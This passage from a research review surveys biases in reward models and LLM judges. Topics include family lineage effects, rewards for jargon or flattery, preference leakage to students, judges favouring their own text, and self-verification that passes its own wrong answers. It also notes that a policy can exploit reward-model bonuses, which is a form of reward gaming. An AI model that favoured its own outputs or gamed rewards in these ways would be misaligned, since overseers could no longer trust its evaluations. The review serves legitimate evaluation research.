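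The base models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even before any chat training. Christian and colleagues also compared the chat models by treating the difference between them as a reward. If training with a KL penalty of strength λ reaches its optimum, the new policy π and the old policy π₀ satisfy

r(y) = λ ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + constant

One can therefore calculate the reward that would turn any given model into another. Christian and colleagues weighted the result so that words neither model would write did not dominate. In the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, "Freedom" ranked first among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

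Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical data and settings. On the Skywork preferences, the gap between the two narrowed during the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps and then stayed open. With another dataset, the gap shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. That amount did not close the gap between either model and one built on Qwen. Two public reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their developers had used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

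One-word answers are very different from the paragraphs that reward models usually score, but these results suggest how the family bias in RewardBench 2 could arise without any difference in quality. A reward model starts from a network that already assigns higher probability to some replies than to others, and preference training only partly overwrites this.

### Surface features learned from preference data

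Preference data can introduce biases that reward models from different families share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied biases toward five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each, exaggerating the feature and otherwise changing as little as possible. They tested four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on Skywork data. Three people compared each original answer with its rewrite, and their majority vote was the standard for judging the models.

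The reward models chose the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. People mostly shared the preference for lists, so it is not necessarily a mistake, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time. The average disagreement over the five features was 39.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this miscalibration, but it measures how often the models and people chose differently, not how accurate the models' probabilities were.

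They then examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer used a list, that answer was labelled better 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, that answer was labelled better 54.4% of the time. Even the smaller imbalance can affect every comparison a reward model makes between an answer with jargon and one without. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 54.4% chance of winning corresponds to a bonus of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points, so if two answers are otherwise equal, the one with jargon always scores higher. A policy trained against this reward model can gain the bonus on every answer by using jargon.

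The training data cannot be the only source of these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested general models as judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. The researchers did not train the same base model on different preferences, so they could not measure how much of each bias came from the data.

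Adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version loses reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often reward models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Results on the original RewardBench stayed about the same.

### High benchmark scores and poor training results

Malik and colleagues also tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in use, and found that they do for best-of-N sampling. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers by the Tulu 3 8B SFT model to each question from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

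The same Tulu model was trained against 17 reward models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested on nine tasks. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1. The table shows six of the reward models.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
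| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score improved the policy by only 0.4 points. By contrast, all nine reward models that scored at least 49.8 on the benchmark and were built on Tulu and trained on the Tulu mix brought the policy's score to between 59.5 and 60.7, so differences in benchmark score within this group made almost no difference to the policy.

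Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to a mismatch, arguing that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy and that its training prompts should resemble those used in reinforcement learning. The mismatch in lineage hurt results more than the mismatch in prompts, and the gap persisted with a weaker KL penalty. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

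This shows when training fails but not why. The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 answers from the Tulu model, so they could evidently rank what the policy wrote at the start. The problem must come from something that doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, such as the distances between scores or how the reward models score answers that appear only later in training.

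The evidence that lineage matters is also narrow. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, which excluded Qwen. They tested only three reward models with a different lineage from the policy, and only one starting policy. Training a Llama Instruct policy against both kinds of reward model would show whether lineage matters or those three are simply bad for reinforcement learning.

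### Accurate scores that barely differ

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a reward model can rank answers perfectly and still be of little use in reinforcement learning. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the differences between them, because training makes an answer more likely to the extent that it scores above the policy's average. The paper therefore studies reward variance, the average squared difference between an answer's score and the policy's mean score for the same prompt.

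Suppose a policy writes right answers half the time, wrong answers the other half, and almost never gibberish. Two reward models score the three kinds of answer as follows.

| | Gibberish | Wrong answer | Right answer | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Reward model 2 | 0 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.0001 |

Both reward models rank every pair correctly and use the full range from 0 to 1. For a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, training raises the right answer's number in proportion to that answer's probability times the difference between its score and the mean score. This product is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2 with reward model 1 and 0.5 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.005 with reward model 2, so training starts 40 times more slowly with the second.

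The variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. If a weaker policy writes gibberish half the time and the right answer the other half, both reward models have a variance of 0.25 and work equally well. Razin and colleagues prove that which reward model works better can depend on the starting policy, even among equally good starting policies. They also prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

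The main experiment used a reward model called ArmoRM to supply the true quality scores and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters as the policy. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of public comparisons and comparisons of the policy's own answers. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order. The policy trained against it improved more slowly than policies trained against reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. For the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true score levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could start to fall.

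Across the six reward models other than ArmoRM, the true improvement after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy correlated best, at 0.94. These figures rest on only six models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to make their case. High variance alone was clearly not enough. In a further experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest rise in that model's own score but not the largest true improvement. Which of the four was best depended on the policy. ArmoRM, which supplies the measure of true quality, is itself built on Llama 3, so that measure may also be biased.

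The variance was 0.63 after training only on comparisons of the policy's own answers, and 0.31 after training only on public comparisons. This could help explain the results of Malik and colleagues, since the Tulu mix contains answers by the model they used as the policy. It does not explain why a Llama-based reward model trained on the same mix did worse than the Tulu-based ones. Malik and colleagues cite the theory but do not test it on their own reward models.

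### Judges that favour their students

Models can also be related through training data. Developers often train a small model, the student, on answers written by a larger one, and then have a large model judge the student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge favours students trained on data that the judge or a related model generated.

"Preference Leakage: A Contamination Problem in LLM-as-a-judge" uses GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. Each teacher answers the same 30,000 prompts, and each set of answers is used to train a separate copy of the same pretrained model, called a student. Both teachers then judge their two students' answers against each other. For each student, let w be its win rate according to its own teacher and m the average of its win rates from both judges. The preference leakage score is the average of (w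 − m)/m over the two students.

In one case, a Mistral-7B student of GPT-4o was compared with a Mistral-7B student of Gemini. The GPT-4o student won 55.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge and 36.8% with Gemini as the judge. The average is 45.95%, and the win rate under its own teacher is 19.9% higher in relative terms. The Gemini student won 63.2% with Gemini as the judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, so its win rate under its own teacher is 16.9% above its average. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

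If both judges agree, the score is zero, whichever student is better. A positive score shows that each judge rates its own student higher than the other judge does, but not which judge is wrong. On 100 questions that people also judged, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least. Consistent with this, the score averaged over two chat benchmarks was between 16% and 28% for every pair of teachers that included Gemini, but between −0.1% and 1.7% for the pair of GPT-4o and Llama.

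Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students.

| Relation between the judge and the author of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author is a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Author is a student of the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
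| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

When a student of the judge wrote the training data for a second student, the judge favoured the second student almost as strongly as the first. The bias was much weaker within a family. The low score for different series may partly reflect weaker judges, because a judge that often guesses brings every win rate closer to 50%, which lowers the score.

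The score was also higher when students imitated the teacher's answers (23.6%) than when they trained with DPO on the teacher's preferences between answers (5.2%).

Much of the bias appears to come from style. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove stylistic features but keep the content. With Gemini 2.0 in place of the discontinued Gemini 1.5, this lowered the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, either change lowered the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. The remaining bias may come from style that survived the rewriting, or from judges that value different content and pass this preference on to their students.

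When asked, the judges could not reliably identify their students' answers, scoring between 30% and 53% on two-option questions. A small classifier trained for the purpose matched 82.4% of answers to the correct student out of three, so the answers contained recognisable traces of their teachers. A judge can evidently respond to such traces without being able to identify their source.

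## Language models that recognise and prefer their own text

The judges that Li and colleagues tested favoured their students' answers but could not reliably identify them. A judge might be better at identifying text it wrote itself. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models can identify their own summaries of news articles and whether they prefer those summaries. The models they tested are now several generations old, but later studies still build on the experiment or dispute its conclusion.

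### The summary experiment of 2024

The articles came from two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, with 1,000 from each. People had written a one-sentence summary of each XSUM article and a short list of highlights for each CNN/DailyMail article. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model also each summarised every article.

In the paired test, a model read an article and two summaries, one of them its own, and answered "1" or "2" when asked which it had written. A separate prompt asked which was better. The score was the probability the model gave to its own summary. In the single-text test, the model read one summary and either answered yes or no when asked if it was the author, or rated the summary from 1 to 5.

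Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. The researchers therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two probabilities. If a model gives its own summary a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the summary's score is 0.6.

GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 73.5% accuracy. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The single-text test was harder, and only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance. GPT-4 strongly tended to answer that it had not written a text, even when it had, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer that they had written every text.

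In the paired test, the models also preferred their own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of quality, so they took pairs of models and added the score each gave its own summaries against the other's. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.5 against GPT-4's, the total is 1.2. Two judges that agreed would total 1, whichever wrote better summaries. The totals exceeded 1, so each model rated its own summaries higher than the other model did.

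### Does recognition cause preference?

Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using pairs from 500 articles, and tested them on the other 500. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the skill carried over from one collection to the other. Self-preference also rose, and across the models it increased roughly linearly with self-recognition. This fits their hypothesis that a model prefers its own text because it recognises it.

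Fine-tuning could have changed both scores for some other reason, so the researchers trained more copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. Their scores fell on the same line. Two of the controls are weak evidence, because a model that always answers "1" or answers at random scores 0.5 on both tests whether or not it can recognise its own text. The other three are more informative but don't rule out a shared cause. For example, if a model's own summaries are longer than the alternatives, training it to pick the longer summary may raise both scores.

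The effect of the main training could also have a simpler explanation. The two prompts are nearly identical and both ask for "1" or "2", so a model that has learned to pick its own summary in response to one may do the same for the other.

Causation could also run from preference to recognition. Panickssery and colleagues checked whether the fine-tuned models had simply started to write better summaries, and found that judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries. But a model asked which text it wrote might still name the one it considers better. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and co-authors in which this happened. With a different set of prompts, their models showed no consistent self-recognition and chose the answer they considered best, whoever had written it.

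In another test, the prompt stated who had written each summary, sometimes with the labels swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either dataset. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also finds that such labels can push a judge's scores in either direction. The label-swapping test doesn't show that a judge infers the author of unlabelled text.

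Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments support, but don't prove, the hypothesis that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They make this claim only about models as a whole, not about single texts. On XSUM, the correlation between recognising a summary and preferring it rose from 0.41 to 0.74 when they trained GPT-3.5 on 500 articles, but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 when they did the same with Llama 2. They also didn't measure the quality of the summaries, so the models may have preferred some of their own because they were better.

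### Self-recognition in newer models

A year later, *Know Thyself?* (2025) found mostly negative results when it asked ten models whether they had written a given text. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, and most of the models did worse than that. Some claimed many texts by other models, while others almost never claimed any. When asked which of the ten had written a text, they did barely better than chance.

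Some 2026 results are much better. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) had a Claude model identify which model wrote each of a set of political analyses, without training it for the task. Claude attributed 79.1% of its own texts correctly, compared with 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. The paper presents this as evidence of self-recognition, but a model that answers "Claude" whenever it is unsure would also get a high figure for its own texts. Ruling this out requires knowing how often Claude attributed other models' texts to itself. Its overall accuracy was 70.4%, against 20% by chance, which does show real skill at the task.

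The strongest results come from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They collected short stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies and asked leading models to name the author of each, without tools or a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the three companies contributed equal numbers of texts, Opus 5.5 must have correctly attributed more than 90% of Anthropic's. No model got more than 35% right for the other eight companies. The models usually mistook texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, perhaps because some developers train their models on the output of others.

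These models can therefore recognise their own company's style, which is less specific than recognising their own text. They were also asked who wrote the text, while *Know Thyself?* asked each model whether it was the author, a question that some models answer with a habitual yes or no. A model that can name an author when asked may not use that information when it judges quality. Desai and colleagues report one small piece of evidence from detecting machine-written stories. Two detectors scored GPT-6.1 Sol's stories above Claude Opus 5.5's, so recognising their own writing seemed to have little effect. But that task doesn't involve judging quality, so it can't settle whether current models prefer their own text.

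### When a judge is right to prefer itself

A model that writes better answers than its rival should prefer its own. Suppose the model acting as judge answers 80% of questions correctly, its rival answers 50% correctly, and their successes are independent. Out of 100 questions, we would expect the following:

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 40 | 40 |
| Judge wrong | 10 | 10 |

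On 50 questions, exactly one of the two answers is right, and on 40 of those the right answer is the judge's. A judge that always picked the right answer would therefore prefer its own on 80% of these questions. If the judge also solved every question that the rival solves, it would be right to prefer its own answer whenever only one answer is right.

Suppose a less reliable judge picks its own answer in 38 of the 40 cases where that answer is right and in 6 of the 10 where it is wrong. Overall, it picks its own answer in 44 of 50 cases, or 88%, only 8 points above the perfect judge. The 6 mistakes in the 10 cases where its own answer is wrong are a much clearer sign of a problem.

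Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, made this distinction using tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems from MATH-500, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and programming tasks from MBPP+. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders. The researchers call a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer is right and the other is wrong, and harmful if its own answer is wrong and the other is right. In the example above, 38 of the 44 self-preferences, or 86%, are legitimate, and the harmful rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

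Models that solved more problems preferred their own outputs more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tasks. They were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. On MATH-500, about 97% of the largest Qwen model's self-preferences were legitimate, compared with about 95% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On the other two tasks, the figures were between 81% and 89%.

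When the strong models were wrong, however, they usually still preferred their own answers. If Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other answer was right, it preferred its own in 86% of cases on MATH-500 and 73% on MMLU. This harmful rate generally rose with a model's ability, most clearly on these two tasks. A strong judge therefore makes fewer harmful choices overall, because it is seldom wrong, but it prefers its own answer in a larger share of the cases where it is wrong.

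Part of that rise may be due to the questions, because a strong model fails mainly on hard ones, where any judge is likely to go wrong. A judge that wrongly calculates the answer as 10 will also prefer an answer of 10 to the correct answer of 12, no matter who wrote it. Chen and colleagues did not test how often the judges accepted similar mistakes by other models.

### How much bias survives a baseline

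Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, supplied this test. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and a reference model had answered correctly. They then replaced the judge's answer with a wrong one by a third model and asked the judge to compare again. The measure of self-preference is the difference

s(own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer)

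where s is the probability that the judge prefers that answer to the correct one. If a judge gives its own wrong answer 0.60 and the third model's wrong answer 0.55, only 0.05 of the preference can be due to authorship. The other 0.55 shows how the judge treats wrong answers to this question in general. For tasks without an answer key, such as summaries, "wrong" means that other language models had judged the answer inferior.

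Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier sets of experiments this way, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, making 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

The self-preference disappeared altogether for summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average probability of 49%, about 18 points less than it gave other models' inferior summaries. On XSUM, the difference was 23 points in the same direction, and GPT-3.5 behaved similarly on both collections. These figures depend on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were inferior, and the two GPT-4 results are based on only 59 and 104 summaries. Still, they don't support the idea that GPT-4 favoured its own poor summaries.

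The average reduction hides a strong effect of size. The table shows the results for the Qwen2.5 models on MMLU.

| Judge | Wrong answers tested | Preference for own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 173 | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7B | 111 | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14B | 70 | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| 32B | 66 | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72B | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

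The raw preference changes irregularly with size, but the excess rises with each increase in size. On AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions, the excess was close to zero or negative for the three smallest Qwen models and rose from 4.9 points at 7B to 11.9 at 32B. A considerable bias therefore remains for large models on some tasks. Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU but none on MATH-500.

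The other model's wrong answer might differ from the judge's, and the judge might agree more with its own. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also ran the comparison using only third models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise, so disagreement about the final answer is unlikely to explain the whole excess. The judge may still find its own argument more convincing or its own wording more familiar.

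The baseline could also remove some real bias. If a Qwen judge favours all Qwen models, and the third model is another Qwen, the subtraction removes the advantage they share. The result measures how much the judge prefers its own answers to those of the comparison models, some of which may be from the same family.

The two studies disagree about whether it helps for a judge to reason before giving its verdict. Chen and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered the harmful rate, and that models trained for long reasoning lowered it further. Roytburg and colleagues, using the baseline, found no consistent benefit from step-by-step reasoning, and self-preference tended to rise in the Qwen models. They didn't focus on models trained for long reasoning, so the larger reduction that Chen and colleagues found in those models may still hold. Reasoning could also help a judge spot wrong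 answers by any author, which would lower the harmful rate without changing the excess.

### Familiar wording and shared beliefs

A judge may prefer its own text because it finds the text easy to predict, without recognising the author. The usual measure is perplexity. If a model assigns the probability pᵢ to the i-th of n tokens, given the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

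Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity when the same model scores it. Another author's text can have equally low perplexity, and a judge that favours low-perplexity text should favour that text just as much.

According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), Wataoka and co-authors found in 2024 experiments that what looked like self-preference was a preference for text the judge could easily predict, whoever had written it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* adds that post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference, as a judge, for predictable writing. Most of any such preference must therefore come from elsewhere, such as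 pretraining.

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found that the model's own text was more familiar to it, with much lower perplexity, than text by people or by models outside the Llama family. But this difference in perplexity had little to do with which texts the model labelled as its own. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports from the same work that the chat-trained version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text in several tasks, while the pretrained version did poorly. The researchers also found a direction in the model's internal states that they could use to make it label a text as its own or not.

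Changing the wording is a more direct test. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing some words with synonyms reduced both self-recognition and self-preference. Having the judge paraphrase the competing answer should have reduced both further by making the two answers sound alike, but self-recognition and harmful self-preference rose instead. The paper's explanation is that when style no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge chooses the one whose content it agrees with. This favours its own answer, since a model is likely to agree with what it wrote.

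A preference for one's own text can also be part of a preference for machine-written text in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and co-authors in which five models had to choose between products, research papers and films. One description in each pair came from a person and the other from one of the same five models. Żatuchin assumes that the share of trials in which model j chooses the text of model i is

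y = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ (if i = j)

Here μ is a general average, aᵢ measures how strongly the models as a group favour model i's text, and bⱼ measures how strongly model j favours machine-written text in general. The own-model premium γ is the preference for a model's own text that these three terms don't explain. Because each of the five models judges text from all five, γ equals the average of the five shares for models' own texts minus the average of the other twenty shares.

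Models chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Across all three kinds of item, the difference was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test would have detected a true difference of 5 points 97% of the time, so a large preference for their own text over other models' text is unlikely, but a small one could exist. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time.

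The order in which the options appear also affects measured self-preference. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 19.5 percentage points less often than the other four models chose those same descriptions. However, Llama decided 72% of these cases by position, which moves its share towards 50%. In cases where a model made the same choice in both orders, Llama chose its own descriptions 1.9 points more often than the others did.

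This result suggests that the same general preference may partly explain why, in the 2024 experiment, all three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. But the models in the reanalysis are also old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and choosing a product from its description differs from judging an answer.

Żatuchin applied the same test to an experiment by Tan and co-authors, in which four models answered questions using one retrieved text and one model-written text. The premium for a model's own text was 14.8 points. But that text repeats the answer the model would already give, so the experiment can't separate a model's preference for its own writing from its agreement with the content. The premium was also almost as large for text by other models in the same family.

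### Verifying one's own solutions

Self-preference biases comparisons of models, and in a verifier it lets wrong solutions through. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models solve problems from nine sets, ranging from Sudoku to general knowledge, and verify solutions. They compared how models verified their own solutions, those of other models in the same family and those of models from other families.

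Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. It predicts how much accuracy improves if the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Suppose 60% of a solver's answers are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 60% of the wrong answers, 69% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 9 points. If it accepts only 30% of the wrong answers, 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 points.

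Models gained least from verifying their own solutions and most from verifying solutions from other model families. Better solvers accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Verification accuracy did not reveal this problem, because it rose with solving ability in all three settings (self, same family and other families). For the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, training for reasoning raised the false-positive rate of self-verification and reduced the gain from it, but improved verification of other families' solutions.

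However, the three settings differ in which models solve the problems. When a strong model verifies itself, it checks a strong solver's work, and Zhou and colleagues found that strong solvers' mistakes are harder to catch. The average over other families includes many weaker solvers. A strong solver also has less room to improve, since one that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Part of the advantage of verifying other families' solutions may therefore come from the solvers being weaker. A fairer comparison would give the same solutions to several equally capable verifiers, only one of which wrote them. The family labels are also loose, because Lu and colleagues count the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model as different families.

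To test whether similarity matters, they converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close two models' solutions were on average, for 24 pairs of models within a family and 108 pairs across families. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar, and across families the gain fell significantly as similarity rose. Two strong models may write similar solutions because both are usually right, so similarity could partly reflect strength here too.

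Another reason for the small gains is that some models already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Verification helped most in mathematics and logic, including Sudoku, where checking a finished grid is much easier than filling it in. Checking a factual answer, however, takes much the same knowledge as giving it, so a model that has learned a false fact is likely to repeat the mistake as a verifier.

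In Hard2Verify, the set of competition solutions described earlier, three leading models of 2025 checked their own and one another's solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions, but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Since it was also weak at catching its own mistakes, this looks like self-preference.

But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of mistakes in Gemini's solutions. Since another model struggled to find those mistakes too, Gemini's difficulty with them may have nothing to do with authorship. Pandit and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 checks its own work more reliably than Gemini does. All three verifiers found Claude's mistakes the easiest to catch, including Claude itself, which accepted most steps whoever had written them. Only 4 of Claude's 72 solutions were entirely correct. Isolating the effect of authorship would require subtracting both the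 difficulty of each solver's mistakes and the leniency of each verifier, as Żatuchin does for product descriptions. With only three models, such an estimate would be very uncertain.

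## Judges trained on comparisons they wrote themselves

A model that overlooks its own mistakes can still write a worse answer on purpose. The developer then knows which answer is meant to be worse, so nobody has to label the pair. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) at Meta trained a judge on such pairs to avoid using human labels, which are expensive and go out of date as models improve.

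### One instruction through the loop

The data came from 20,582 reasoning questions that people had asked a chatbot. Suppose one of them is the earlier question about paint for the walls of a 4-by-5-metre room.

1. A model answers the question as usual. The walls measure 45 square metres and need 4.5 litres.
2. The same model writes a closely related question with a different meaning, for example about the ceiling, and answers that one well. The ceiling measures 20 square metres and needs 2 litres.
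3. The answer about the ceiling becomes the losing reply to the question about the walls.
4. The judge reads the original question with both answers, in random order, and writes 15 judgments with reasoning. A script keeps one judgment that picks the intended winner, or drops the pair if there is none.
5. Fine-tuning on the kept judgments produces a new judge, which writes the judgments for the next round.

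Every round restarts fine-tuning from the original model, Llama 3 70B Instruct, so only the judgments carry over from one round to the next.

The judge wrote only part of its training data. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from Mistral, wrote both answers in each pair and the judgments for the first round, and Llama wrote the later judgments. When Llama wrote the answers and the first judgments too, the judge scored 81.4 on the main benchmark after one round, compared with 83.9 when Mixtral wrote them. In both setups, the same model wrote both answers in a pair, as in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, so the judge couldn't pick the better answer by recognizing which model wrote it.

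A training example printed by Wang and colleagues shows how this way of building comparisons can fail. The instruction is "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers apply the same formula and reach 35%, but the first calls the result a percentage difference and the second calls it a percentage increase, presumably because the altered instruction asked for an increase. According to the judgment, both calculations are correct but the first answer is better because "percentage difference" is the more specific term, so the example trains the judge to justify an almost arbitrary choice.

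The filter in step 4 rarely removes such pairs. A judge that picks at random between two equally good answers will agree with the intended label at least once in 15 attempts with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁵, or more than 99.99%. Even if the judge picks the intended winner only 10% of the time, the filter keeps the pair with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁵, about 79%. The filter mainly drops pairs on which the judge almost always disagrees with the label. Some of those labels are wrong, but others correctly mark the mistakes the judge most needs to unlearn.

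### Gains per round, and a comparison with human labels

The main test was *RewardBench* (2024), the predecessor of RewardBench 2. In it, an evaluator picks the better of two answers. Wang and colleagues also ran their loop on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human annotations, using people's ratings to decide which answer should win. The judge still wrote its own reasoning. The table shows the overall score and two of the four categories, Reasoning (mathematics and code) and Chat Hard (pairs designed to mislead a judge).

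| Round | Altered instructions: overall | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Human labels: overall | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.4 | 58.9 | 78.5 | 75.4 | 58.9 | 78.5 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 69.0 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 75.4 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 72.4 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 87.0 | 74.2 | 87.8 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 87.0 | 77.2 | 85.1 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 81.0 | – | – | – |

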